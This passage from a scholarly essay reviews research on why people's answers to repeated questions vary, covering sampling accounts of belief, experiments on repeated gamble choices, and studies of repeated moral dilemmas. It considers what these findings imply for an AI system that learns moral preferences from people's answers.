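Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, defend sampling as a sensible way to think. Consulting everything one believes takes too long, they argue, so people draw a few samples from their beliefs and go with the majority. If an option is right with probability *p*, and the person draws an odd number *k* of samples, they choose it with probability

q = Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k−j), summed over every j greater than k/2,

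where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* samples out of *k*. The chance that their choice is right is then *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.7 the formulas give these values:

| Samples per answer | Probability of answering A | Flip rate | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
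| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 |

The first sample raises the chance of being right from 50% to 58%, and ten more add only another nine percentage points. If sampling takes time, a person with many decisions to make can do better overall by deciding quickly. Vul and colleagues calculate that, when a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, one sample is best if drawing a sample takes more than a tenth as long as carrying out the choice.

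This argument works well for long runs of small decisions. It would be a strange basis for allocating a real kidney, but it may well describe how a participant judges dozens of hypothetical patients.

The table also shows that frequency can differ from credence with only a few samples per answer. With three, a person with a credence of 0.7 answers A 78% of the time. People also seem to vary how much they sample. Vul and colleagues reanalysed 25 studies of probability matching and found that participants came closer to always choosing the likelier option when matching would have cost them more money. The correlation was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.81. Because this correlation is across studies, rather than within the same people at different stakes, other differences between the studies could have contributed to it.

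To measure how far people were from matching, Vul and colleagues raised the odds of the more likely option to a power. A power of 1 means exact matching. With a power of 2, someone whose credence in A is 0.7 answers A about 84% of the time, and someone who answers A 70% of the time has a credence of only about 0.6. A researcher who sees seven A answers in ten and doesn't know the power cannot work out the credence, just as a researcher who doesn't know the noise scale cannot work out the strength of a preference.

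Much of the evidence for sampling comes from differences between people, whereas the credence reading depends on variation within one person. Vul and colleagues draw on a 2006 study by Griffiths and Tenenbaum, who asked people questions such as how long a cake will spend in the oven in total if it has already been there for 45 minutes. The spread of answers closely matched the spread of baking times that an ideal reasoner would expect. On the sampling account, each participant knew the whole distribution and drew a few values from it. But participants who each remembered only two or three cakes could produce the same spread, and each of them might give the same answer every time they were asked.

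In a related criticism, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei found that two samples per person were enough to explain such data, and argued that reasoning from two samples is qualitatively different from reasoning with a full set of probabilities. *One and Done?* replies that a few samples are poor for estimating a probability but often good enough for making a choice. That may defend the idea that people are rational, but it doesn't show that any one person has a credence of 0.7 in their head.

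Another study that Vul and colleagues discuss involved over 100 people who had learned to sort objects into two categories. On average, their answers matched those of an ideal learner who weighs every possible sorting rule, but each person seemed to settle on one or a few rules and apply them to all seven test objects. If people adopt moral views in the same way, someone who is deeply divided could answer a whole session from one view and never change an answer. Their other view would appear only if they drew a view again before a later session.

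### Two guesses from one person

The best-known evidence of sampling within a person is Edward Vul and Harold Pashler's 2008 "crowd within" experiment. They asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked for a second, different guess, some immediately and others three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess alone.

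The result held up in a pre-registered replication by Steegen and colleagues (2014), with both the immediate guesses (471 participants) and the delayed ones (140 participants). This is the one pre-registered replication listed in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, from the replication register kept by the research-training organisation FORRT. *Corrigendum* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2015) corrected the study's target sample sizes, but the study had recruited more people than the corrected targets required.

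Averaging a person's two guesses helps because their errors partly cancel unless they are perfectly correlated. If the errors average zero and have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 10% less than the variance of a single guess. The finding that averaging helps counts against the idea that the first guess is the best a person can do and the second is the first with noise added, since the average would then be less accurate than the first guess.

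The benefit of averaging does not count against the noise reading, because someone who has a single settled estimate and reports it with fresh random error each time would also benefit. The experiment shows that a second answer can contain new information, but so can a second reading from an imprecise instrument. Some of the variation also arose because participants had to give a different guess. For moral questions, researchers have no agreed answer from which to measure the error.

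A philosopher could try to define degrees of belief so that they match the frequencies of a person's answers. Frank Ramsey tied degrees of belief to how far a person is prepared to act on them, and Bruno de Finetti tied them to betting odds. Icard, in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, ties them to sampling. When a person looks at a cloudy sky, their probability of rain is roughly the proportion of times that their mental model of the weather would produce rain if they ran it repeatedly. If each answer came from one sample, the frequency of an answer would then equal the person's degree of belief in it by definition.

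Icard limits the proposal to quick, largely unconscious judgments and doesn't mean it to cover a doctor who stops to work out whether to prescribe penicillin. A participant who thinks hard about the two patients is more like that doctor than like someone who glances at the sky and judges whether it will rain. It is also unclear what a moral version of the proposal would sample, because "A has the better claim" isn't an event that, like rain, happens in some mental simulations and not in others.

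### Close calls and options on a par

A person with no moral uncertainty can also answer A 70% of the time if they think the two claims are nearly level. A defender of the credence reading can reply that a larger change to the case would distinguish this person from someone who is morally uncertain. Suppose A would gain fifteen years from the transplant instead of ten. Someone who had thought the claims nearly level should now choose A almost every time. Someone who samples between a view based on waiting time and a view based on years of life should still answer B 30% of the time, because fifteen years is still less than B's twenty. The reply works best when each view considers only one factor, as these do. If both views weigh waiting time against years of life, but at different rates, the extra five years could make both favour A.

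Some philosophers doubt that there is always a fact about which of two options is better, and without such a fact a person has nothing to be uncertain about. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, defends the small improvement argument against the objection that one option is better, or the two are equal, and we can't tell which. The credence reading depends on that objection, since a credence of 0.7 that A has the better claim makes little sense if neither claim could be better. Chang replies with the example of a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea. You may judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. You have tasted both, and you are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what you could be ignorant of.

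Chang grants that a sceptic could accept this about drinks and still say we are ignorant about harder matters, such as which of two ways of distributing goods is more just. For cases where we lack that authority, *The Possibility of Parity* describes an appointments committee comparing two philosophers. The members read everything, debate it thoroughly, and conclude that neither candidate's work shows more talent. They believe they have positive evidence for that conclusion, not just that they have failed to find a winner.

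None of this shows that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks that Mozart and Michelangelo may be neither equally creative nor one more creative than the other. Chang imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. If one small step can't make comparable artists incomparable, Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo. Chang concludes that the two are on a par. The argument looks like the old puzzle about how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but Chang argues in the last part of the paper that it is not a puzzle of that kind.

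If the two patients are on a par and the person knows it, they have zero credence that either patient has the better claim. They might still choose A seven times in ten because the question makes them pick A or B. The best defense of the credence reading is that survey participants are very different from Chang's committee, since they answer within seconds and many of them have surely not ruled out that one patient has the better claim. That seems right to a point, but it shows only that doubt could explain why their answers change.

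The small improvement test doesn't distinguish parity from sampling. If A would gain eleven years instead of ten, a person who samples between the two rigid views would still answer A 70% of the time. The waiting-time view already favored A, and the other view still favors B, because twenty years is more than eleven. So a person whose answers don't change after a small improvement may be divided between principles or may see the patients as on a par. Economists have run into a similar problem with incomplete preferences in experiments with gambles.

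### Certain people who flip and torn people who don't

The bettors in the experiment by Agranov and colleagues show that a person can vary their answers without doubting which option is better. A person can also be unsure and still give the same answer every time, as happens under two of the four rules. Someone with a credence of 0.55 in A will never change their answer if they report the view they find more likely, or if they carefully weigh the stakes. Someone who remembers their last answer and wants to seem consistent won't change it either.

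In *Taking Probabilistic Choice Seriously*, Konovalova and Pachur sort the causes of variable choice into three groups. Some variation arises as people take in and process information, for instance when their attention shifts or they recall different memories. Some is a response to real uncertainty about the world. The rest arises when people carry out a choice they have already made, often because they are bored or short of time. Beliefs could plausibly produce the second kind and part of the first, but a record of answers mixes all three.

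The best response is to replace the claim that frequency equals credence with a weaker one, that people flip more on questions where their credence is closer to one half. This holds for any fixed number of samples, as the formula in *One and Done?* implies. It also holds for the noisy rule when the stakes are the same on both views. A flip is then a reason to suspect doubt, but a steady answer is little reason to rule doubt out. Researchers can test the weaker claim by asking people how sure they are.

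### Sampling considerations instead of beliefs

If people do sample when they answer moral questions, they may sample reasons instead of whole moral views. Zaller and Feldman's account of political surveys is of this kind, and it falls between the noise reading and the credence reading. They define a consideration as a reason for favouring one side of an issue. Suppose 80% of the considerations in a person's head favour a liberal answer and 20% a conservative one. If the person answers from whichever consideration comes to mind first, they will give the liberal answer 80% of the time.

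On this account, as on the noise reading, each person's answers scatter around a stable central tendency. But here the less frequent answers rest on reasons the person has, so they are not errors. People who average over more considerations should answer more consistently, just as people who draw more samples do. Zaller and Feldman cite evidence that politically informed people, who also tend to have more to say about an issue, do answer more consistently.

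The account was tested with a 1987 survey of 457 people in May, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. Respondents answered questions about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans, and said what had come to mind. In May, one teacher emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education.

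Half the respondents explained their thoughts just after answering. Among those whose remarks on job guarantees all pointed the same way across both interviews, 91% gave the same answer twice. Among those whose remarks were evenly balanced, the figure was 50%, but this group had only seven people. People may have tailored these remarks to justify the answer they had just given. The other half described their thoughts before answering, and the corresponding figures were 88% and 63%. On the sampling account, people whose considerations all agree should never change their answer. Zaller and Feldman attribute the changes in this group mainly to mistakes in classifying the remarks.

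They also found that conflict within a single interview hardly predicted whether a person would change their answer. The teacher did not sound torn in either month. This fits poorly with the credence reading, which would most naturally describe someone with this record as about half convinced of each side. The teacher seems instead to have been strongly convinced of one side in May and of the other in June.

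An interviewer can also change a share of considerations more easily than a credence. In one Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of respondents in one half of the sample would allow communist reporters into the United States. Interviewers first asked the other half whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, and the figure rose to 73%. Respondents learned nothing new about reporters from the earlier question, but it probably made them think about fairness. Similarly, a few questions about jumping queues might turn a seven-to-three split on the kidney into nine to one, even if the person still thought waiting time should count exactly as much as before.

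## Laboratory experiments on repeated choices between gambles

Economists have mostly studied inconsistent answers by asking people to choose between gambles for real money. Participants are told the payoffs and probabilities, so they aren't unsure about the facts, yet they still change their answers. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, credits Mosteller and Nogee with noticing in 1951 that people accept a bet more often the more it is worth to them, whereas a simple theory predicts that they would always accept a given bet or always refuse it. In 1969 Amos Tversky showed people ten pairs of gambles twenty times each, with other questions in between, and many of them gave different answers to the same question. Hey and Orme found the same in 1994, and so have many others.

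Economists disagree about why people choose differently when offered the same pair of gambles more than once. People might mix their answers on purpose, they might have one preference but make random errors when choosing, or they might not know which gamble they prefer.

### Mixing on purpose

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students in Los Angeles ten questions, each a choice between two gambles. The gambles paid tokens worth five cents each, and the number of tokens depended on the roll of a four-sided die. In three questions, one gamble was at least as good as the other on every face of the die, which economists call dominance. In three "easy" questions, one gamble was clearly better but did not dominate the other. The four "hard" questions had no obvious winner.

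In the first part of the experiment, the students answered each question three times, with the repeats scattered among other questions and not announced. They also answered it a fourth time with an extra option, which was to pay one token and let a computer toss a coin to choose between the gambles. In a later part, they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, and knew in advance that they would. Only one round, drawn at random, counted for payment, so nobody could build a portfolio of different bets.

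The table shows four of the questions, with the share of students who did not give the same answer all three times.

| Type | First gamble (tokens) | Second gamble (tokens) | Far apart | In a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 98, 98, 98, 98 | 103, 103, 103, 103 | 0% | 0% |
| Easy | 23, 23, 30, 30 | 5, 5, 5, 31 | 3% | 1% |
| Hard | 10, 10, 90, 90 | 32, 45, 45, 56 | 45% | 45% |
| Hard | 13, 30, 51, 81 | 19, 32, 38, 86 | 51% | 38% |

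Over all the questions, 90% of students changed at least one answer when the repetitions were far apart, and 71% did when they were consecutive. The flip rate instead measures how often two answers to the same question disagree. When a student's three answers to a question are not all the same, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the average flip rate for a question is two thirds of the share of students who changed their answer to it. Across the four hard questions, the average flip rate is about 0.30 for distant repetitions and 0.27 for consecutive ones. These rates are much closer together than 90% and 71% because the students who changed their answers in consecutive repetitions did so on more of the questions.

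Changed answers in the consecutive repetitions are hard to explain as mistakes, because a student who has just compared two gambles has little reason to reach a different verdict two seconds later. The median time on a hard question was seven seconds at first and two seconds for each repeat. Those repeats took no longer than repeats of a dominance question, so students seem to have moved the mouse without thinking again.

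Agranov and Ortoleva also asked the students why they had varied their answers. Two assistants who did not know what the study was about sorted the replies. Of the 52 students who had varied their answers to a question repeated in a row and whose replies both assistants classified the same way, 41 said they had done it deliberately, usually to hedge or diversify. Six said they had changed their minds, one was indifferent, and none called it a mistake.

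Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the inconsistency was deliberate randomisation, meaning that a person prefers some chance of each option to having either one for certain. Someone unsure how cautious to be with money might prefer a mixture because the risky gamble looks bad by a cautious standard and the safe one looks bad by a bold standard, but a mixture is tolerable by both. This preference for a mixture would explain why 61% of the students varied their answers in both parts. Another 23% did so only when the repetitions were far apart, as theories of noise or changing utility would predict, and 6% never did.

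This classification assumes that a person's utilities stay fixed through three consecutive repetitions. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge this and say their data would not rule out a theory in which a new disturbance arises at each repetition.

Three shorter experiments tested whether people vary their answers to a repeated question only when the bets are small. In one, 26 students at the California Institute of Technology repeatedly answered a hard question with stakes ten times higher, and half of them still varied their answers. In another, 34% of 47 students varied their answers when choosing between sums of money paid now and in two weeks.

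The last of these is closest to a moral question. In it, 57 students chose between $13 each for themselves and two strangers, and $17 for themselves, $27 for one stranger and $1 for the other. The first option splits the money equally, while the second gives more in total. Students knew they would answer three times in a row, and 42% changed their answer at least once. By the same conversion, the average flip rate was 0.28, about the same as for the hard gambles.

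### How often people want to mix

In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) measured how much two options could differ in value while people still chose to randomise between them. They gave 165 students a series of choices between a gamble that paid $20 or nothing at even odds and a sure amount that rose row by row from $0 to $20. Instead of picking one option, the students wrote a number from 0 to 10 in each row, which set their chance of getting the gamble. Under expected utility theory, a person should randomise in at most one row, the one where the sure amount is worth exactly as much to them as the gamble.

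Among the 148 students who never chose an obviously worse option, 72% mixed the two options in more than one row. On average, they mixed for every sure amount between $5.30 and $11.90, though many gave one option only a small chance. When Agranov and Ortoleva counted only rows in which both options had at least a 40% chance, 53% of students still had a range, on average from $8.30 to $10.90.

The students also answered the same question in the ordinary way, choosing one option per row. The amount at which they switched from the gamble to the sure money was usually near the middle of the range over which they were willing to mix. Someone who appears to value the gamble at exactly $8.50 may therefore be willing to mix at sure amounts up to several dollars higher or lower. Agranov and Ortoleva say that people may mix because they have a real taste for it or because they can't rank the options,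 two explanations that would produce the same behaviour.

### The case for noise

In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that people sometimes like to mix their choices when a researcher makes that possibility obvious. But they deny that this explains why people change their answers when the same question is repeated at different points in an experiment.

They start with the hard and easy questions. Agranov and Ortoleva had argued that closeness in value could not explain who changed their answers, because the difference in expected utility explained little more once they controlled for whether a question was hard. But the average payoffs of the two gambles differed by at most 7.25 tokens in every hard question and by at least 15 tokens in every easy one. Agranov and Ortoleva had used a pilot study to pick hard questions that people answered slowly and were evenly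 split on, which are the usual signs that two options are close in value. Hardness and closeness were therefore almost the same thing in their data, and no regression could have separated their effects.

The dominance questions are a problem for this reply. A sure 98 tokens and a sure 103 tokens are closer in value than the gambles in most of the hard questions, so if each gamble's value came with its own random error, people should often have changed their answers, but nobody did. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues concede the point, having found that only 4 of their own 103 participants were inconsistent on a dominance question. They note that the difficulty disappears if the person's attitude to risk varies instead, since every attitude to risk favours more money. So even if choices are noisy, the noise looks more like Ben's changing standpoint than Ana's random disturbances.

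In their first experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues added 30 pairs of gambles to fill the gap between easy and hard. Participants in Zurich chose four times from each of 37 pairs, with the repetitions spread out. The researchers estimated each person's attitude to risk from 20 other pairs, so that they used different answers to measure how close the gambles were and how inconsistent people were. The further apart two gambles were in expected utility, the more consistent people were, with a correlation of 0.71 across pairs. People were inconsistent in 50% of cases for the old hard pairs, 16% for the new pairs and 1.5% for the old easy pairs.

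Participants then saw each pair again and could choose a mixture directly by picking an urn of four balls, with zero to four for one gamble and the rest for the other. If someone had been mixing on purpose, their urn should match their earlier answers. For example, someone who picked three balls for gamble A and one for B should have chosen A three times out of four.

Participants picked a mixed urn 945 times, and the urn matched their earlier answers in only 15% of those cases. They couldn't be expected to match perfectly, because nobody knew in advance that they would see each pair four times. But if they had chosen at random each time, with the probabilities they preferred, about 41% of the urns should have matched. Two other results look even worse for deliberate mixing. In 61% of the cases where someone picked a mixed urn, they had earlier given the same answer all four times. In about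 half of the cases where someone had changed their answers, they picked an urn with no mixture, although mixing was free.

The other two experiments let people leave choices to a coin toss. In the one with halved payoffs described earlier, the share of choices left to a free coin rose only from 4.7% to 5.5%. The third experiment varied the price of the coin for 221 online participants. They used a free coin 12% of the time but one costing 10 to 50 pence only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of them never paid for one.

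Someone who wants to mix their choices can vary their own answers for free, so they don't need to buy a coin. This objection would be stronger if people had used the free coin more. When the same participants answered a question four times without a coin, they were inconsistent in 32% of cases, and how often a person used the coin was almost unrelated to how inconsistent they were.

Most of them were also trying to be consistent. About 90% had noticed the repetitions, and 84% of those said they had tried to give the same answer each time. Of the 31 who had not tried, only 10 mentioned hedging. In Los Angeles, by contrast, most of the students who gave different answers to the same question when it was repeated in a row said they had done so deliberately. Telling people they are about to answer the same question three times may suggest that the researcher expects some variety.

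The two sets of results conflict less than the argument suggests. People often seem to vary their choices deliberately when they know a question will be repeated, while noise explains more of the variation when the repetitions are scattered and unannounced. Evidence from unannounced repetitions is more relevant to an AI system that learns from people who happen to meet the same question twice.

### Letting people choose again from their own mixture

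Adeney tried to distinguish between all three explanations in one experiment. In the first part, participants could build a mixture of two gambles. In the second, they chose between that mixture and one of the original gambles, again with the option of mixing the two.

Suppose someone asks for a 70% chance of gamble A and a 30% chance of gamble B. If they like the mixture for its own sake, they should choose it over both A and B. If they prefer A but choose noisily, they should tend to choose A over the mixture, which gives only a 70% chance of A, and the mixture over B. If they don't know which gamble they prefer, they should decline to answer both the original question and the related one.

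Adeney recruited 900 people online and dropped 224 of them, mostly for failing comprehension questions. Two groups set their mixtures with a slider, and one of those groups learned before the second part that their own mixtures would reappear. The third group gave ten separate answers to each question, which made up their mixture. The table covers cases where someone mixed in the first part and answered the related question in the second.

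| Version | Fits a taste for mixtures | Fits noise | Noise fit expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 15% | 76% | 60–69% |
| Slider, with notice | 24% | 76% | 60–68% |
| Ten separate answers | 11% | 78% | 60–68% |

(Some answers fit both accounts. The lower figure for random answers assumes that both parts are random, and the higher one keeps people's actual first answers and randomises only the second.)

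The explanation that people like mixtures does badly here, since random answers would fit it 18% of the time. It does better when people know they will see their mixture again, so some of the others may not have recognised theirs. The explanation that inconsistent choices are noise does better than chance in every version, but its fit of three quarters is less impressive given that random answers would fit it two thirds of the time.

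The margin also depends on how Adeney treats people who split their first answer evenly. The figures for random answers are correct only if every even split counts as fitting the noise account, whatever the person does next. Even splits make up about 31% of the cases in the first slider group. Among the other cases, about 65% fit the noise account, against 55% expected by chance. This is still evidence for a stable lean in one direction, but it leaves much of the behaviour unexplained.

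Adeney concludes that when people's choices are mixed, a policymaker should usually give them the option they chose most often, not a mixture. The experiment supports the advice against mixtures better than the advice to use the most frequent choice. It shows that most people do not especially want the mixture they built, but it tests only whether a person favors the same option twice. Ben would do that too, although the option he chooses most often may not be the better one for him on average.

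### Whether opting out measures doubt

Adeney's participants declined to answer only about 9% to 13% of the questions in the first part, depending on the version. In the first slider group, people who had declined a question declined the related one later 24% of the time, compared with 6% for people who had answered. But if they couldn't rank the gambles, they should have declined nearly every time. Adeney infers that uncertainty about preferences contributes little to mixing.

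However, an uncertain person had little reason to opt out. Anyone who declined to answer received a random mixture that they could not see beforehand, while anyone who answered could choose an even split or any other mixture. A person with no idea which gamble they preferred therefore lost nothing by answering, and a person who disliked unknown odds had a reason to answer. Declining did not even save time, because everyone had to wait ten seconds before moving on. The wait was a sensible precaution against people skipping questions to finish early, but it also removed one of the few reasons an undecided person might have had to skip.

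Adeney recognises most of this, calls the measure a likely lower bound, and adds that people usually prefer answering to not answering. Leaving out the 24 people who declined every question in one part of the study may have lowered the measure further. Some were surely careless, but others may have been the most undecided people in the sample.

The test also misclassifies undecided people who do answer. It counts them as noisy if they choose an even split, or if they are 70% inclined towards A and answer accordingly in both parts. The low rate of opting out is good evidence that people will state a preference when asked, but much weaker evidence that they have one.

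### Preferences that are incomplete or imprecise

Economists say that a person who has no ranking of two options has incomplete preferences. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, looked for such preferences by giving participants a list of choices between two urns of red and black balls. Participants picked a colour and won €15 if a ball of that colour was drawn. The first urn's contents were known and went from all red to all black, changing by five balls with each row of the list. The second urn held an unknown mixture that stayed the same. In each row, participants could choose either urn or say they were indifferent, in which case chance decided.

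Someone who gives the unknown urn a single chance of winning, such as 45%, should be indifferent in only one row, since five more or fewer winning balls in the known urn would make one urn better. About half of the participants said they were indifferent in several rows. When a sure payment replaced the unknown urn, hardly anyone chose indifference more than once, so these participants were not just being lazy. Cettolin and Riedl suggest that they had several probabilities in mind for the unknown urn and could not rank the urns when those probabilities favored different urns.

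A taste for randomising could produce the same pattern as incomplete preferences, so Cettolin and Riedl designed a further experiment to tell them apart. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), they found that about half of the people who showed the pattern behaved as if they had incomplete preferences, and about a third as if they liked to randomise. The rest fitted both descriptions. If half of all participants showed the pattern, then roughly a quarter had incomplete preferences by this test, which is a good deal more than Adeney's opt-out rate suggests.

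Doubt and a taste for mixing may also go together. *Difficult Decisions* describes an experiment in which people who behaved as if they could not rank uncertain options were also more likely to randomise deliberately. This would make sense if people randomise because they cannot decide, and it suggests that a sharp division between the two motives is artificial.

Another approach is to ask people directly whether they are sure of their preferences. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, had participants compare a gamble with a list of guaranteed amounts, 50 pence apart. For each amount, participants could say they were sure they preferred the gamble, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. They then had to mark a single point at which they would switch from the gamble to the money, and this point determined what they were paid. An imaginary participant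 in the paper is sure they prefer a gamble that pays either £35 or £17 to any amount up to £23, sure they prefer £27 or more to the gamble, and unsure in between.

On average, 87% of participants reported such an interval for a given gamble. They had no financial reason to report it accurately, and some may have guessed that the researchers wanted to hear about uncertainty. Cubitt and colleagues therefore checked whether the intervals followed a sensible pattern. The average interval was £1 wide for a gamble between £18 and £14 and £6.55 wide for one between £30 and £6. Both widths are about a quarter of the gap between the prizes, but the share fell to about an eighth for a 99% chance of £22.50, where there is much less to be unsure about. This suggests that people were not just marking a fixed share of whatever list they saw. The intervals did not shrink or grow systematically when people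 valued the same gamble again.

Cubitt and colleagues found that wider intervals of unsureness were strongly associated with more variation in the paid switching points when the choices were repeated. This fits the weaker form of the credence reading, though both the unsureness and the variation could also arise because a participant valued the two options almost equally.

It is also unclear what people are reporting when they say they are unsure. Bayrak and Hey, in *Understanding Preference Imprecision*, observe that "preference imprecision" seems to mean different things to different people, including vagueness, incompleteness, randomness and indecisiveness. A person who thinks a gamble is worth about £25 may have an exact value in mind that they can't quite identify, or may have no exact value at all. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, notes that the standard theory of choice treats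 people's attitudes as precise when they are often fuzzy. If that is right, averaging someone's inconsistent answers will produce a precise number even when the person has no precise value in mind.

### From gambles to moral questions

An advantage of gambles over moral dilemmas is that some questions about them have an answer nobody disputes. Anyone who takes 98 tokens over 103 has made a mistake, and participants almost never did this, which shows that they were paying attention. A researcher could try the same check with kidneys by describing one patient who has waited longer, would gain more years of life and has more dependants than the other. But this works only for people who think that all three features count in a patient's favour. Someone who thinks that having dependants should not matter, or should count against a patient, isn't making a mistake when they give an answer the researcher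 didn't expect. When the right choice between two patients is disputed, there is no payoff to check the answer against, and participants never learn afterwards that they chose the wrong patient.

People's reasons for deliberately mixing their answers also differ between gambles and moral choices. People who vary their bets mostly say that they are hedging. A participant in a hypothetical kidney study has nothing to hedge, but might want to be fair. The economist Mark Machina described a mother with one treat and two children who would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child. Agranov and Ortoleva cite an experiment in which about a third of people with money to divide chose a lottery between keeping €7.50 and giving both people €5. A participant who gives the kidney to patient A seven times and to patient B three times might be completely confident that each patient deserves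 a chance in proportion to their claim. Their answers would look like credences of 0.7 and 0.3, and a system that always picked A for them would be doing something they think is unfair. Offering participants a lottery between the patients, as these experiments do with urns and coins, would help identify such people.

The strength-of-preference effect is the finding most likely to carry over to moral choices, since people are probably also less consistent about patients whose claims are close. It is much less safe to assume that noise explains most mixed moral choices, because the experiments had no way to detect moral doubt. People choosing between two gambles, like Chang's coffee and tea drinker, are the authority on which one they prefer. Someone choosing between two patients can be sure which one they would pick and still be unsure whether it is the right one. Adeney's three explanations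 don't cover this person, who would answer every question and show no special liking for mixtures. If the doubt sometimes changed their answer, they would be counted as noisy.

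## Studies that repeat the same moral question

Psychologists have repeated moral questions much less often than economists have repeated gambles. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong published *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* in 2022, they knew of only one earlier study that had directly examined how often people change their verdict on the same moral case. Two projects on kidney allocation have since repeated moral questions many more times. Together, these studies give a fair idea of how often people contradict themselves on hard cases, but reveal much less about why they do.

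### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people only by causing another person's death. In one, a visitor to a chemical plant can press a switch to divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. In another, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Participants rated whether the character should act, using a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle.

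Participants rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, and a third time after a similar gap. The researchers changed the characters' names between the first two rounds so that people would be less likely to recognise a dilemma and repeat their old answer. The table compares the first two rounds for 288 people, nearly all in the UK, 241 of whom also completed the third round.

| Dilemma | Correlation between ratings | Changed sides | Average move of those who changed sides (points) |
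|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.62 | 16% | 3.43 |
| Gas | 0.55 | 20% | 3.39 |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 10% | 3.40 |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 8% | 4.55 |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 16% | 3.22 |
| Baby | 0.74 | 12% | 3.35 |

The average correlation between people's first and second ratings was 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. About half of all ratings changed by at least one point. On average, 14% of participants switched between "should" and "should not", and about another 11% moved onto or off the middle of the scale.

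The share of people who changed sides is a flip rate, but the correlation is not. The transplant dilemma had the fewest changes of side but one of the lower correlations. Probably almost everyone thought the surgeon should not kill the patient, and when people give such similar ratings, a few changes can lower the correlation sharply. If everyone were equally inconsistent, a flip rate of 14% would mean that each person gave their less usual verdict about 8% of the time.

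People who changed sides moved an average of 3.6 points out of a possible six, whereas a move just across the middle of the scale, from 3 to 5, is only two points. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people change sides only when they are close to indifferent. The average move was especially large on the transplant dilemma, at 4.55 points, but some of those participants may have mixed up the two ends of the scale.

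A few careless people can't account for most of the changes, though. Over the six dilemmas, 46% of participants never changed sides, 33% did so once, 16% twice and about 5% more than twice. The figures would be quite similar, at 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%, if everyone had an independent 14% chance of changing sides on each dilemma.

### Three explanations for the changes

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested three explanations and found little support for any of them. One was that sacrificial dilemmas are unusually unstable because they set one serious moral concern against another. But the correlations for the dilemmas are similar to those for other moral questionnaires, which range from 0.44 to 0.82. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, an earlier report on the same project, Rehren (2020) predicted that the dilemmas would be less stable than the items on two general moral questionnaires,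 but found them about as stable. The comparison is imperfect because the studies used different scales and gaps between sessions.

People may also have become more confident, and so given more extreme ratings the second time. Growing confidence can't explain why someone would change sides, and it doesn't seem to explain the smaller changes either, since only 45% of them were towards the end of the scale. However, the researchers didn't ask people how confident they were, and an extreme rating is not always a confident one.

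The most important possibility for an AI system is that people had reasons for changing their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argued that such changes should last, but concluded that the changes they observed did not generally persist. People who had changed sides on a dilemma between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change sides on it again, with odds almost five times as high.

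That conclusion seems too strong. Only about 12% of verdicts changed sides between the second and third rounds. Because that rate is so low, even with five times the odds of changing sides, only about a third of the people who had already changed sides did so again. The other two thirds kept their new verdict or moved to the middle. These fractions are rough, because the researchers' statistical model also adjusts for differences between people and between dilemmas.

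If each verdict were an independent draw between two answers, someone who had just changed sides would have a 50% chance of changing again, however strongly they leaned towards one answer, because their latest verdict would be equally likely to be their usual answer or the other one. A figure of a third is lower, and would fit a mixture of lasting changes and random ones.

The other evidence about reasons supports Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's suggestion more clearly. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness were no more likely to change sides, and scores for reflection and enjoyment of thinking were linked to only small differences, in opposite directions. Nearly half of the participants said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study, but only 16% said they had changed their mind as a result. Those people accounted for about 19% of the changes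 of side. People often misremember why they changed an answer, so the 19% figure is imprecise, but it would have to be far too low for reasons to explain most of the changes.

The researchers did not test whether passing circumstances affected the answers. A participant might have been tired, drunk or exposed to a bad smell in one round. Earlier experiments have produced conflicting results on whether such things alter moral judgments at all.

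Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also argue that changing an answer can be a reason to be less confident, even for someone who felt sure both times. If a person says on Monday that the visitor should press the switch and a week later that the visitor should not, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. Without an independent way to tell which, the person is in much the same position as someone who disagrees with an equally competent friend. A changed answer can therefore show that a person ought to be uncertain without showing that they are. The credence reading is about what the person does believe, so it needs further evidence.

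### Stable tendencies behind unstable answers

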